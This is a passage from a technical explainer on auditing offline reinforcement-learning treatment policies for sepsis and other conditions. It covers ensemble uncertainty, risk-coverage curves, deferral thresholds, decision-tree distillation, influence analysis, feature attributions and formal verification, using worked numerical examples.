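With $k=1$, A falls from 0.62 to 0.43 and B from 0.60 to 0.59, so the policy recommends B. The user sees only "B", not that the estimate for A was uncertain or that two of the five networks estimated a much higher value for A than for B.

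The user would see the same "B" if 900 records had shown that A's value was 0.43, and a doctor would then have good reason to avoid A. In the first case, nobody knows which is better, so the doctor could reasonably choose A if B has a side effect that matters for this patient. A hospital looking for treatments to compare in a trial would also want to know about A.

In this example, any $k$ above 0.11 leads to B. Ghasemipour and colleagues used a $k$ of 4 or 8 on the maze tasks where their method did best. With a $k$ of 4, A's score would be −0.14, which is impossible if the scale runs from 0 for death to 1 for survival. After this subtraction, a Q-value is no longer a predicted outcome, and a doctor should never see it presented as one. "Four standard deviations" also doesn't correspond to any particular level of confidence. The researchers tried different settings in a simulator and reported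 those that performed best, which a hospital can't do with patients.

Keeping the missing information would take almost no extra work. For each decision, the program can store the average and standard deviation for the chosen action and its closest alternatives before it subtracts anything.

### Why the networks have to learn separately

Pessimism can also backfire during training. As in fitted Q-evaluation, each network moves its estimates towards a target. The networks can compute their targets separately or share a pessimistic one:

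$$\text{separate: } y_i=r+\gamma Q_i(s',a')\qquad\text{shared: } y=r+\gamma Q_{\text{low}}(s',a')$$

Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that, for very wide networks, the shared target can produce a higher estimate than the networks would have learned without pessimism, even though that target applies pessimism at every step.

This happens because a network can't adjust one estimate without affecting others. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for one decision and 0.3 for a second, and lowering the second decision's target by 0.3 raises the estimate for the first by 0.2. The first decision then loses 0.1 and gains 0.2, so its "pessimistic" value ends up 0.1 higher than its estimate without a penalty. With separate targets, the errors from both decisions pass through each network before the spread is measured. If the errors are unrelated, the first decision's standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.2^2}$,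 or about 0.22, and subtracting it can only lower the estimate.

The researchers looked for the problem in 1,000 small artificial datasets and found at least one optimistic estimate in 221 of them. They then tested both designs on a standard benchmark in which a four-legged robot learns to cross a maze from recordings of other journeys. Out of 100, the method with separate targets scored:

| Maze task | Best earlier method shown | Four networks | 64 networks |
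|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" data | 71 | 83 | 90 |
| Large, "play" data | 40 | 47 | 73 |
| Large, "diverse" data | 48 | 58 | 71 |

With shared targets, ensembles of both sizes failed these tasks completely, although the programs differed by only two lines of code. On simpler running tasks, 64 separately trained networks did no better than four.

The running tasks may be closer to medicine in that their data often came from a policy that did much the same thing each time, as doctors do when they follow a guideline. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that when the records cover only a narrow range of behaviour, the ensemble's spread isn't enough, and the method needs an extra penalty on actions absent from the data. The training data contain no poor actions, so the networks have little basis for predicting how badly one would turn out. A hospital with a strict protocol should therefore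 check the number of records as well as the spread.

### Networks that share most of their weights

Several designs make an ensemble cheaper by having its members share parts. Ghasemipour and colleagues measured their training speed relative to a single network:

| Design | Four members | 64 members |
|---|---|---|
| Fully separate networks | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| One network with separate final layers | 0.92 | 0.88 |
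| One network with separate inputs and outputs | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Shared weights with small adjustments for each member | 0.72 | 0.29 |

On the maze tasks, the three cheaper designs were unreliable and failed with most settings.

Nguyen and colleagues developed a version of the last design. Each layer has one shared table of weights $W$, and each member $k$ has two short lists of numbers, $v_k$ and $s_k$. Multiplying the lists together gives a simple table known as a *rank-one matrix*, which rescales the shared weights:

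$$W_k=W\circ(v_ks_k^\top)$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying the two tables entry by entry. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten separate networks need 655,360 weights, while ten members of this kind need 70,656. Training took 17.8 seconds per round, compared with 103 seconds for an established ensemble method, and used about half the memory. Some of the time saving came from other changes, such as updating the policy half as often.

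The policies also outscored the next best method, averaging 84 on the 15 simulated datasets compared with 74. But Nguyen and colleagues tested them only on the simpler running tasks, not on the mazes where Ghasemipour and colleagues had seen a similar design fail. They also trained every member on a shared target, the lowest of the members' estimates, a practice Ghasemipour and colleagues warn against. Their only direct check of the uncertainty was to fit a curve with one input, where the estimates did spread out beyond the training data.

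Taking the lowest estimate makes the number of members control the caution. For normally distributed estimates, the lowest of two is on average about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of ten about 1.5, and the lowest of 20 about 1.9. On one walking task, the effect was dramatic:

| Members | Score | Average Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 300 billion |
| 5 | 93 | 410 |
| 10 | 113 | 373 |
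| 15 | 23 | −5 million |
| 20 | 0.4 | −2 trillion |

A developer would know from the absurd Q-values to avoid using two, 15 or 20 members. A hospital would find it harder to choose between five and ten, because it couldn't try out both policies as the researchers did.

### A sepsis system that measured both kinds of uncertainty

Nanayakkara and colleagues combined an ensemble with a distributional method for treating sepsis. Every hour, their system chooses one of nine actions, each of which pairs one of three fluid levels with one of three vasopressor levels. They kept the list short so that the records would contain many examples of each action.

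To describe the patient, they added a simple model of the circulation, which treats the arteries as an elastic pipe that resists the flow of blood. In this model,

$$\text{mean arterial pressure}=\frac{\text{stroke volume}\times\text{heart rate}\times\text{resistance}}{60}$$

where stroke volume is the amount of blood the heart pumps per beat. A network estimates the stroke volume and resistance from the patient's history, and the model's equations convert them back into blood pressures, which training compares with the chart. The researchers randomly blanked out 10–25% of the inputs to stop the network from simply copying the latest reading.

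These estimates could help distinguish a patient with a failing heart from one with relaxed blood vessels and the same low pressure. But at a given heart rate, the equation determines only the product of stroke volume and resistance. A stroke volume of 60 with a resistance of 1.2 gives the same pressure as a stroke volume of 72 with a resistance of 1.0, so the network has to use the patient's history and assumed normal values to distinguish them.

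Nanayakkara and colleagues then trained 25 networks on different bootstrap samples. Each network predicted a full distribution of outcomes for every action. The width of a distribution measured aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between the 25 distributions measured epistemic uncertainty.

The two kinds of uncertainty could move in opposite directions. As dying patients neared death, the predicted outcomes varied less, but the 25 networks' predictions moved further apart. The researchers attribute this growing difference between networks to the rarity of near-death states in the data and the many ways sepsis can worsen. For patients who recovered, both kinds of uncertainty fell as discharge approached. The networks' predictions also differed more for patients who were unlike most of those in the records.

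This is how a sensible measure should behave, but the article's main text doesn't test whether the most uncertain estimates were wrong most often. The bootstrap samples were much smaller than the full dataset, which exaggerates the spread. The 25 networks also seem to have used the same estimates of stroke volume and resistance. If so, the spread wouldn't reflect errors in those estimates.

Agreement between networks can't make up for information they all lack. The system consistently recommended vasopressors for patients near death, while doctors gave them about 40% of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. Recommending the drug only when a set percentage of the networks favoured it barely changed this pattern. But the data didn't record when families had decided to stop treatment. None of the 25 networks had this information, so their agreement isn't evidence that the doctors were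 wrong.

To choose an action, the system gives each one a preference score:

$$P(s,a)=\beta\,\operatorname{softmax}(Q)(s,a)+(1-\beta)\,G(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

The softmax converts the Q-values into positive numbers that add up to 1, $G$ is the estimated probability that a clinician would take the action, and $u$ is its epistemic uncertainty. The user sets $\beta$, the weight on the learned values, and $\lambda$, the penalty for uncertainty.

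Suppose there are only two actions. The usual one has a Q-value of 10.0, and clinicians choose it 70% of the time. The alternative has a Q-value of 10.2. Applying the softmax to these Q-values gives 0.45 for the usual action and 0.55 for the alternative. With $\beta=0.5$ and no penalty, the usual action scores higher, at 0.575 to 0.425. With $\beta=0.9$, the alternative scores higher, at 0.525 to 0.475. If the uncertainties are 0.02 for the usual action and 0.10 for the alternative, setting $\lambda$ to 1 puts the usual action ahead again.

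This is more transparent than pessimism in training because the user can see the three components of the score and change their weights. However, a doctor cannot tell from the patient's condition whether $\beta$ should be 0.5 or 0.9, and the score adds a probability to a measure of difference between distributions, with no natural way to convert one into the other. Hospitals would have to fix both settings in advance. Otherwise, a doctor could adjust them until the system recommended what she had already decided to do.

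### Checking whether confidence predicts errors

A measure of confidence is useful if low confidence goes with mistakes. To check, developers can take many comparisons between two actions or policies, sort them by confidence, and see whether the errors collect at the bottom. If the program answers only when its confidence is at least $\tau$, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{comparisons answered}}{\text{all comparisons}},\qquad\text{risk}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{comparisons answered}}$$

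This coverage is the share of questions that get an answer, which has nothing to do with the coverage of a confidence interval. Plotting risk against it for every threshold gives a *risk-coverage curve*. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 comparisons:

| Lowest confidence answered | Comparisons answered | Wrong among all answered | Wrong among the 200 just added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 5% | 5% |
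| 0.8 | 400 | 7.5% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 600 | 11% | 18% |
| 0.6 | 800 | 15% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 20% | 40% |

If confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, every row would show about 20%. The curve depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving all of them wouldn't change it. It therefore doesn't measure *calibration*, which is whether a confidence of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right. In the table, the 200 comparisons with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 are right 90% of the time, so those confidence values are slightly too low.

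*Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence* (Koul, Phielipp and Fern, 2022) introduced a benchmark for uncertainty methods because researchers, including those who developed ESRL, usually judged such methods only by how well the final policy performed. The benchmark covers seven simulated control tasks. Each question is which of two policies would earn more reward over the next 10 to 50 steps from given starting points, and the right answer comes from the simulator. Questions on which the two policies were nearly equal were left out.

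The main method trained 100 networks to predict what happens after each action, used each network to simulate both policies, and took a vote, with the size of the majority as the measure of confidence. If the program answered every question, it was wrong 37% of the time on the hardest task, a running robot, and 16% of the time on a walking robot. Errors became more common as simulations got longer, rising on the walking task from 3% at 10 steps to 26% at 50. Increasing the ensemble from ten networks to 100 made little difference.

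In most cases, the program answered at least half the questions at every threshold. This would happen if the networks all agreed on at least half of them, including some they got wrong. A user who wanted only the safest fifth of the recommendations could not select them.

Koul and colleagues also tried basing confidence on a confidence interval for the average difference between the policies. They took the results as encouraging, because the area under the curve, where lower is better, fell on two of the three robot tasks. But they draw each curve as a straight line from zero risk at zero coverage to the first real threshold. A useless measure that gave every question the same confidence would therefore have an area of half the overall error rate:

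| Task | Voting | Confidence interval | Same confidence for every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 0.219 | 0.191 | 0.187 |
| Hopping robot | 0.141 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Walking robot | 0.068 | 0.078 | 0.080 |

The last column is calculated from their error rates. The interval's scores are almost identical to those in that column, so its apparent advantage probably comes from giving nearly every question top confidence. Voting beats the useless measure on the walking robot and three of the four maze tasks, which is better evidence that its confidence is informative.

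Such an interval can be overconfident because it narrows as developers train more networks, even without new data. In the example with actions A and B, the average difference is 0.02, with a standard deviation of about 0.19 between networks. With five networks, the interval method would give about 17% confidence that A is better. With 1,000 networks that had the same average and standard deviation, it would give 99.9%, even though there would still be only the same few records of A.

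Hospitals have no simulator to supply the right answers, but developers can substitute a state with 900 records of each of two doses and treat the average outcome for each dose as correct. They then hide all but six records of one dose, retrain the program, and note which dose it recommends and with what confidence. Repeating this for many states and random selections of records gives a risk-coverage curve. This procedure tests whether the confidence measure responds properly to a shortage of data, but common states may be easier than rare ones. It can't detect confounding, which affects the 900 records as much as the six.

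### Recommending, offering a choice, waiting or deferring

Recommending a single action makes sense when it is probably better than the alternatives, by enough to matter, and appears in the records of enough different patients. The share of networks that favour an action is a weak basis for judging that probability unless it has passed a check like the one above, because the networks, unlike ESRL's draws, don't come from a stated posterior distribution.

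Sometimes several actions are about equally good, and the program can offer all of them. Tang and colleagues proposed *set-valued policies* for this purpose in 2020. A simple rule includes every action whose Q-value is within a chosen fraction $\zeta$ of the best:

$$\Pi(s)=\{a:\;Q(s,a)\ge(1-\zeta)\max_{a'}Q(s,a')\}$$

If four doses have Q-values of 0.62, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.50 and $\zeta$ is 0.05, the cut-off is 0.589 and the doctor sees the first three. She can then choose by cost, side effects or the patient's wishes. The rule requires rewards that can't be negative. On a scale where death scores −100, the best action might have a value of −20. The cut-off would then be 95% of −20, or −19, and even the best action would fall below it.

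Such sets are needed because several actions can have nearly the same value. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that the nine actions had very similar values for healthier patients, because a mistake lasting an hour was easy to correct. The choice of action also seemed to matter little in most states of Lee and colleagues' diuretic study.

Similar estimates don't prove that two actions are equivalent, though. A and B, at 0.62 and 0.60, would both be in the set. But given A's standard deviation of 0.19, and assuming normal errors, the chance that their true values are within 0.05 of each other is only about 21%. A safer rule would offer an action as equivalent only if it is very likely to be within an agreed margin of the best. Small losses can also add up, so if a doctor gives up 5% of the remaining value at each of 18 steps, the patient could end up with 40% of the best value. Developers can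 allow for this by assuming, when they calculate the Q-values, that the doctor will pick the worst action in each later set.

Gathering more information is worthwhile if the result could change the decision and the expected benefit outweighs the harm of waiting. Suppose a patient's low blood pressure is equally likely to come from lost fluid or a failing heart. Without more fluid, survival is 60% either way. Fluid would raise it to 70% in the first case and lower it to 40% in the second. If the cause is unknown, giving fluid leads to 55% survival on average, so withholding it is better. An ultrasound that reveals the cause would raise survival to 65%, because doctors would give fluid only when it helps. The scan is worth doing if the delay lowers survival by less than five points.

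A test helps only when the uncertainty is about the patient. If A is uncertain because the records contain only six examples of it, an ultrasound won't help, and the hospital needs data from more patients or a trial. Waiting may also be impractical, because Nanayakkara and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty was highest in patients who were getting worse, when doctors have the least time.

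The remaining option is *deferral*, in which the program makes no recommendation and leaves the decision to the doctor. A threshold on confidence determines how often that happens, and the average error rate is a poor guide to setting it. Suppose that doctors working alone would choose the worse option in 20% of the comparisons in every row of the made-up table. The totals, if they follow every recommendation they get, are:

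| Lowest confidence answered | Program's errors | Doctors' errors on the rest | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never recommend | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 160 | 170 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 66 | 80 | 146 |
| 0.6 | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Always recommend | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The best threshold is 0.7. Lowering it to 0.6 gives the program an overall error rate of 15%, still below the doctors' 20%, but the program is wrong in 27% of the comparisons this adds, and the doctors would have done better on those. A hospital therefore needs to know the doctors' error rate at each level of confidence. It should also weigh mistakes by the harm they do, because the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes could still result in a few fatal ones.

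A program may defer much more often for some patients than for others. If it used a threshold on a measure like Nanayakkara and colleagues', it would withhold advice mostly for patients who are deteriorating and give it mostly for those whose choice of treatment matters least. It might then have an excellent error rate but almost no effect on survival. Developers should report how often the program defers for the sickest patients and how much of the estimated benefit remains.

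They should also estimate the policy's value with doctors making the decisions wherever the program defers. In the ten-step example, deferring at seven steps raises the share of matching stays from one in 1,024 to one in eight. The calculation assumes that doctors who see "no recommendation" will treat the patient as they would have without the program.

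## Making the policy readable

A doctor who sees "start a vasopressor, 92% confidence" can't tell which facts about her patient led to the advice, or whether the program relied on a blood pressure reading that she knows is wrong. An auditor has the same trouble with the policy as a whole. Developers can build a policy simple enough to read, or explain a complicated one some other way. In both cases the auditor should ask whether the result shows why the policy acts, whether the action is right, or how sure anyone can be, because a method that shows one of these may be useless for the others.

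### Trees of common choices

A *decision tree* uses a series of questions to sort patients into groups, called leaves. The trees in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* describe doctors' choices, so each leaf contains patients whom doctors treated in much the same way. The policy recommends the most common treatment in each leaf. If 60% of the patients in a leaf received drug A, 25% drug B and 15% drug C, it recommends A for all of them. A looser version keeps the two most common treatments in their original ratio, so 71% get A and 29% get B.

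The researchers tried this first on rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic joint disease. A single tree kept splitting on the patient's previous drug and then repeated the same splits in each branch. So they used separate trees to predict the first prescription, whether the doctor would change the drug, and what the new drug would be. In the records of 1,565 patients, people taking a conventional drug or none were more likely to switch when their disease was more active. Those who switched from a conventional drug were most likely to move to a combination that included a TNF inhibitor, which blocks a protein involved in inflammation. A rheumatologist can compare rules like these with the guideline.

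The readable models predicted doctors' choices about as accurately as a neural network that used the full history. On a measure where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the trees scored 94.9 for arthritis and the network scored 91.8. For sepsis the network did slightly better, with 88.1 against 86.8.

The researchers then estimated each policy's value with weighted importance sampling:

| Policy | Arthritis value | Effective patients | Sepsis value | Effective patients |
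|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual practice | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Best outcome among the two most common | 1.2 | 19 | 80.7 | 16 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Four reinforcement learning policies | −1.8 to 0.0 | 3–7 | 67.3 to 89.3 | 2–19 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1 | 97.9 | 2 |

The arthritis score is 10 minus a measure of disease activity, so higher scores are better. The simplest tree policy beat the doctors by about 1.8 points per treatment stage. Over 50 random divisions of the data, the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, well above the doctors' −1.2 to −1.0. For sepsis the range was 66.8 to 82.9, which includes the doctors' 71.6. These ranges show only how much the estimate varied between divisions of the same patients, although the article calls them confidence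 intervals.

The tree accurately shows that the policy chooses an action because most doctors chose it for patients like yours. That is weak evidence that the action is right. If doctors as a group underuse a drug, the policy will underuse it too. And for the 40% of patients in the leaf who got something other than A, doctors may have had good reasons that weren't recorded in the chart.

### A clear rule with six patients behind it

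It is tempting to think that a readable policy needs no measure of uncertainty, because doctors can judge each rule for themselves. Take this short tree:

- Is the mean arterial pressure still below 65 after two litres of fluid? If not, give no vasopressor.
- If it is, is the lactate above 4? If so, start a vasopressor now. Otherwise, check again in an hour.

Any intensive care doctor can follow this, and it sounds like good medicine, but the evidence for it may be weak. Suppose only six patients with low blood pressure and high lactate got the drug straight away and five survived, while 60% of the 300 whose doctors waited survived. The exact 95% confidence interval for survival with the early drug runs from 36% to 99.6%. If giving the drug early made no difference, at least five of the six would survive 23% of the time. A program that grows a tree from outcomes also tries many cut-offs and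 keeps the ones that look best, so leaves that look good by chance will turn up more often than that.

None of this is visible in the tree, and readers may scrutinize a familiar-sounding rule less than a strange one. The same thing happened with the sepsis trees in the table. When the researchers let each leaf choose among its three most common treatments based on outcomes, the tree stayed just as readable and its estimated value rose from 74.1 to 85.3, but the effective sample size fell from 64 patients to 7.

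Developers can fix this with little effort by printing on each leaf how many different patients received the recommended treatment, how many received the usual one, and an interval for the difference in outcomes.

### A precise interval around an unreadable rule

Reading a policy is useful even when its value is well established, because a policy that improves average survival can still harm a small group of patients. Suppose a neural network's gain in survival has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. One patient in 100 has a failing heart and fluid in the lungs, and the network gives these patients so much more fluid that their survival drops by 20 points. This lowers the average gain by only 0.2 points, so the interval can still be correct. A cardiologist who could read the rule might spot the problem quickly, and the hospital could exclude those patients and keep the benefit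 for everyone else.

Reading a policy can also show when its interval is about to stop being valid. If doctors order a certain blood test only when they are worried, a network may learn to treat having a result as a sign of severe illness. The interval is valid only while doctors keep that habit. Once the hospital starts testing everyone on admission, the network will mistake healthy patients for sick ones.

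### A readable copy of an opaque policy

*Distillation* trains a simple model to imitate a complicated one. Developers feed many patient states to a neural network, record its recommendations, and fit a shallow decision tree to them. *From Black Box to Bedside*, by Lan, Yu and Charles, applies this method to sepsis policies learned from MIMIC-III. The first network's agreement with clinicians was 0.231. Training it to stay close to clinicians' choices raised agreement to 0.906 without lowering the policy's estimated value. The learned policies were then distilled in three ways, one of which fits the Q-values, and the trees' *fidelity* to those policies was at least 0.998.

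Fidelity is usually the share of states in which the tree $T$ and the original policy $\pi$ recommend the same action:

$$F=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[T(s_i)=\pi(s_i)\big]$$

A fidelity of 0.998 allows the tree to disagree with the original policy on 200 of 100,000 decisions. If these disagreements fell at random, 3.5% of patients with 18 decisions each would get different advice at least once. The disagreements probably won't be random, because a tree with four levels of questions has at most 16 leaves, and using those leaves for common kinds of patients raises fidelity most. All 200 disagreements could therefore involve the same rare condition.

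A mismatch between the tree and the network does the most damage for rare patients, who are often the sickest and for whom the network's advice is least reliable. Suppose the network recommends stopping the vasopressor in 200 patients who are close to death, while the tree recommends continuing it. A doctor reviewing the tree sees sensible advice and approves it, but the patients are then treated on the network's advice to stop the drug.

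Overall fidelity can also be high when the copy has learned almost nothing. If a policy recommends no vasopressor in 95% of decisions, a tree that never recommends one has a fidelity of 0.95 but misses every decision to treat. Developers should report fidelity separately for each action, for the sickest patients, and for decisions where the policy departs from usual practice. They can also average the difference in estimated value between the original policy's choice and the tree's, $Q(s,\pi(s))-Q(s,T(s))$, so that serious disagreements count for more. However, the Q-values are least reliable in the same rare states that contribute little to overall fidelity.

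Fidelity has a big advantage over policy value because measuring it requires no outcomes. Developers can run the network on invented patients, so they can test thousands of rare combinations of characteristics that hardly appear in the charts. But even a tree that copies the network perfectly only describes what the policy does. It reproduces the policy's mistakes and doesn't show how many records support each leaf.

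A hospital could also use the tree instead of the network. The tree's fidelity to the network would then no longer matter, but the developers would have to estimate the tree's own value. If the tree and the network agree on 99.8% of decisions, including the dangerous ones, there seems to be little reason to keep the network.

### Explaining by past cases

Doctors often reason from earlier patients, and charts can serve that purpose in an audit. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, look for the records on which a policy's estimated value most depends. A transition is a single step in a patient's record: the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The influence of transition $j$ is

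$$I_j=\hat v_{-j}-\hat v,\qquad \tilde I_j=\frac{|I_j|}{|\hat v|}$$

where $\hat v$ is the estimate from all the records and $\hat v_{-j}$ is the estimate without that transition. If four of six patients survived, removing one death raises the survival rate from 67% to 80%. With 600 survivors out of 900, removing one death changes it by less than a tenth of a point. Refitting the estimator thousands of times would take too long, so the researchers derived exact formulas for importance sampling and for two forms of fitted Q-evaluation.

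A test of the method used 6,863 transitions from 346 intensive care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy being evaluated recommended the most common treatment among the 50 most similar past states. Six transitions each moved the estimate by more than 5%, and an intensive care doctor reviewed them.

One of the six transitions changed the estimate by 29%. The chart showed a sudden, untreated drop in blood pressure. The doctor concluded that the reading was either an error or a brief, unimportant dip, because the patient was alert, with normal urine output and steady pressure before and after. When the researchers replaced the reading with the last normal value, the transition was no longer influential. In another case, a patient deteriorated sharply, but the treatment appeared only in the following step. The doctor attributed this to a wrong time stamp, and moving two fluid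 doses one step earlier solved the problem.

In a cancer simulator, where the true value was known, the estimate was within 1% of that value when the data were adequate, and the method flagged nothing. With too few data, the estimate was off by 38%, and the method flagged a chain of transitions ending in a state where no similar patient had received the policy's next treatment. An auditor can reject such an estimate without consulting a doctor.

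The method can miss problems that affect many records, such as unmeasured confounding. If 200 charts share the same clock error, removing one of them barely changes the estimate. The 5% threshold also depends on where the reward scale puts zero. Suppose removing one record lowers estimated survival from 80% to 78%. If death scores 0 and survival 100, the policy's estimated value falls by 2.5%, and no expert reviews the record. On the AI Clinician's scale, where death scores −100, the value falls from 60 to 56, or 6.7%, and an expert does review it. The expert should judge the record before she knows whether it raises or lowers the policy's estimated value.

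Influence analysis shows how fragile an estimate is and can expose bad data, but it doesn't explain a recommendation. Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use past cases to make the recommendation itself. A neural network turns the patient's history and a candidate action into a list of numbers, $b$. The program looks for a small set of past cases that surround $b$, and gives them weights $w_c$ that add up to 1:

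$$b\approx\sum_c w_c\,b_c,\qquad \hat v=\sum_c w_c\,v_c$$

Here $v_c$ is the outcome of past case $c$. The program computes $\hat v$ for many candidate actions and picks the one with the highest value. If no set of past cases surrounds $b$, the distance from $b$ to the nearest point they can reach, called the residual, measures how far the program is extrapolating. The program discards the candidates with the largest residuals.

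Discarding candidates, the last step, made a large difference on a simulated pendulum whose behaviour varied between episodes. On a scale where zero is best, the method scored −1.25 when it discarded half the candidates and −853 when it discarded none. With 100,000 recorded steps, it scored −1.4, about as well as the best black-box method at −1.5, while copying the most similar past case scored −557.

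Outcomes are harder to estimate for patients than for a pendulum, because two similar patients on the same drug can fare differently. Suppose the program picks three past patients with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two survived. The estimated probability of survival is 0.8, but its standard error is about 0.25 if outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.4, as in the earlier examples. Sun and colleagues also allow $v_c$ to be a learned Q-value, which removes much of that noise, but the doctor then sees three predictions and may mistake them for actual outcomes. A small residual doesn't solve the problem, because it shows only that similar cases exist, not that there are enough of them.

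In data on more than 6,000 patients on a general hospital ward, a version of the method predicted whether doctors would use an oxygen device, about as accurately as a neural network did. The cases it cites show what doctors did, but not whether it helped the patients.

### Feature scores and written reasons

*SHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides a model's output among its inputs. The score for input $i$ is

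$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of inputs and $f(S)$ is the average output when the program knows only the inputs in $S$. In words, it adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much each changes the output, and averages over every possible order.

Suppose a vasopressor's estimated advantage over fluid alone is 0 for the average patient. The estimate is 0.06 if the program uses only this patient's blood pressure, 0.10 if it uses only the previous dose, and 0.12 if it uses both. Blood pressure adds 0.06 when it comes first and 0.02 when it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.04. The previous dose adds 0.10 or 0.06, so its score is 0.08. These scores show the doctor that the advice depends more on the previous dose than on blood pressure, and she might reasonably object to that.

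The scores should explain the difference between two actions, as they do here, because scores for the Q-value of the vasopressor alone might mainly show that the patient is old, which lowers her chances on any dose. When inputs are correlated, as doses and pressures are, the scores also depend on how the program fills in the inputs it treats as unknown. The scores describe the estimate even when it is based on very few records.

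Written explanations are easier to read but harder to trust. In *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026) give a language model the patient's state, the chosen action and passages from a sepsis knowledge base, and ask it to justify the choice. In one sample, the model explains the use of a vasopressor by citing persistent low blood pressure and raised lactate.

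That is a good reason to give a vasopressor, but it may not be why this system chose one. The final choice comes from three models. Two of them predict clinicians' treatments, and they override the reinforcement learning policy whenever their confidence passes a threshold. The system may have chosen the drug because one classifier predicted that clinicians would probably use it, and the language model's prompt includes nothing that would show this. Kumar and colleagues present two sample rationales and report no test of whether such text matches the system's computation.

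Developers can use two simple tests to check a language model's rationale for the policy's advice. They can keep the patient the same, change the action in the prompt from the vasopressor to fluids, and see whether the new rationale is just as fluent. They can also change the lactate to a normal value and run the policy again. If the advice stays the same, lactate alone wasn't decisive, even if the rationale gave it as the reason.

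Tao, Qin and colleagues, in *Delphi*, give their language model more information, including the Q-values and the rules that apply to the patient. One example rule recommends a medium vasopressor dose when blood pressure is low and lactate is high. A patient with a pressure of 55 meets the first condition to a degree of 0.9, and a lactate of 3.8 meets the second to a degree of 0.7. The rule has a weight of 0.8, so its support is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.50. This number is not the probability that the drug will help. A reader can check the written reason against these numbers, but the check isn't conclusive, because the system combines the rules with a neural network's Q-values, which may have determined the decision. Intensive care doctors gave the system's explanations good ratings, but a doctor can't tell from a plausible text whether it matches the computation.

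### Checking every path through a model

*Formal verification* calculates what a policy will do in a mathematical model, without relying on a sample of simulated patients. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, applies it to a public sepsis benchmark with 716 patient states and 25 doses, built from about 17,000 patients. Once the policy has fixed one action for each state, only the chances of moving between states remain, and the probability of survival from state $s$ satisfies

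$$x_s=\sum_{s'}P\big(s'\mid s,\pi(s)\big)\,x_{s'}$$

with $x=1$ for survival and 0 for death. In a toy version, 30% of patients survive at once and 70% move to a state from which 80% survive, so the answer is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 86%. COOL-MC can answer more detailed questions in the same way. In the benchmark, 87.5% of patients survive under the learned policy, and 21.6% survive without ever receiving fluid or a vasopressor. About 54% at some point get the highest fluid dose with no vasopressor, and 10% get the highest dose of both.

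A hospital could use such queries to look for decisions it would never allow, such as withholding vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure. The tool can also calculate bounds that hold under any treatment policy. In this model, between 63.3% and 87.5% of patients survive, and at least 44% reach a state of severe organ dysfunction.

The arithmetic is exact, but it uses probabilities estimated from charts. The 87.5% is the best result any policy can get in that model, and the maximum of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Gross warns that the states lose clinical detail, that the charts date from 2001 to 2012, and that nobody should base treatment on the benchmark. Developers could repeat the calculation on models drawn from a posterior, as in ESRL, and report the range of results.

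COOL-MC also removes the policy's inputs one at a time and recalculates survival. Removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours lowered survival by far the most. A second check shuffled each input's values between states, and the same variable was the most important in 93.4% of states. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose without relying much on the patient's condition. Such a policy could fail in a hospital even if it had a perfect benchmark score.

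A less alarming explanation is that the network may have used the fluid volume simply to tell states apart, since it varies widely between them. The network began by imitating a table of optimal actions and only had to distinguish 716 fixed descriptions. The finding still deserves a follow-up, because Luo and colleagues removed a very similar variable from the AI Clinician's data on the grounds that it was part of the action.

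### Which method for which audit

The case for inherently readable models is that the policy is its own explanation, so the two can't differ. A doctor can dispute a cut-off, and the hospital can change it without changing the rest of the policy. In the arthritis data, the readable model also predicted better.

Some policies don't fit in a short decision tree. A policy that uses heart tracings or the shape of a trend may need a neural network, and a tree with ten levels can have 1,024 leaves, too many to read. Trees built from doctors' common choices also can't recommend treatments that doctors rarely use. If a trial showed that an opaque policy saved 20 more patients in every 1,000, it would be hard to justify rejecting it for being opaque.

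A sensible starting point is to build the readable policy first and evaluate the opaque one against it on the same patients. If the interval for the difference includes zero, the hospital has little reason to accept the opacity. If the network does win, or a vendor offers nothing else, the right method depends on what the auditor needs to find out:

| Question | Method | What to ask for with it |
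|---|---|---|
| Should this become our standard protocol? | A short tree | Patients per leaf, and an interval for each change from usual practice |
| What does this vendor's network do? | A distilled tree | Fidelity for rare states, sick patients and each action |
| Can we believe the estimated value? | Influential transitions | A review by a doctor who doesn't know which way each record moves the estimate |
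| Why this advice for this patient? | Feature scores for the difference between two actions, with similar past cases | The number of similar patients who received each action |
| Does the policy ever do something we forbid? | Formal verification | The same calculation on other plausible models |

Language-model rationales are missing from the table because they are safest as a way of wording the results of the other methods.

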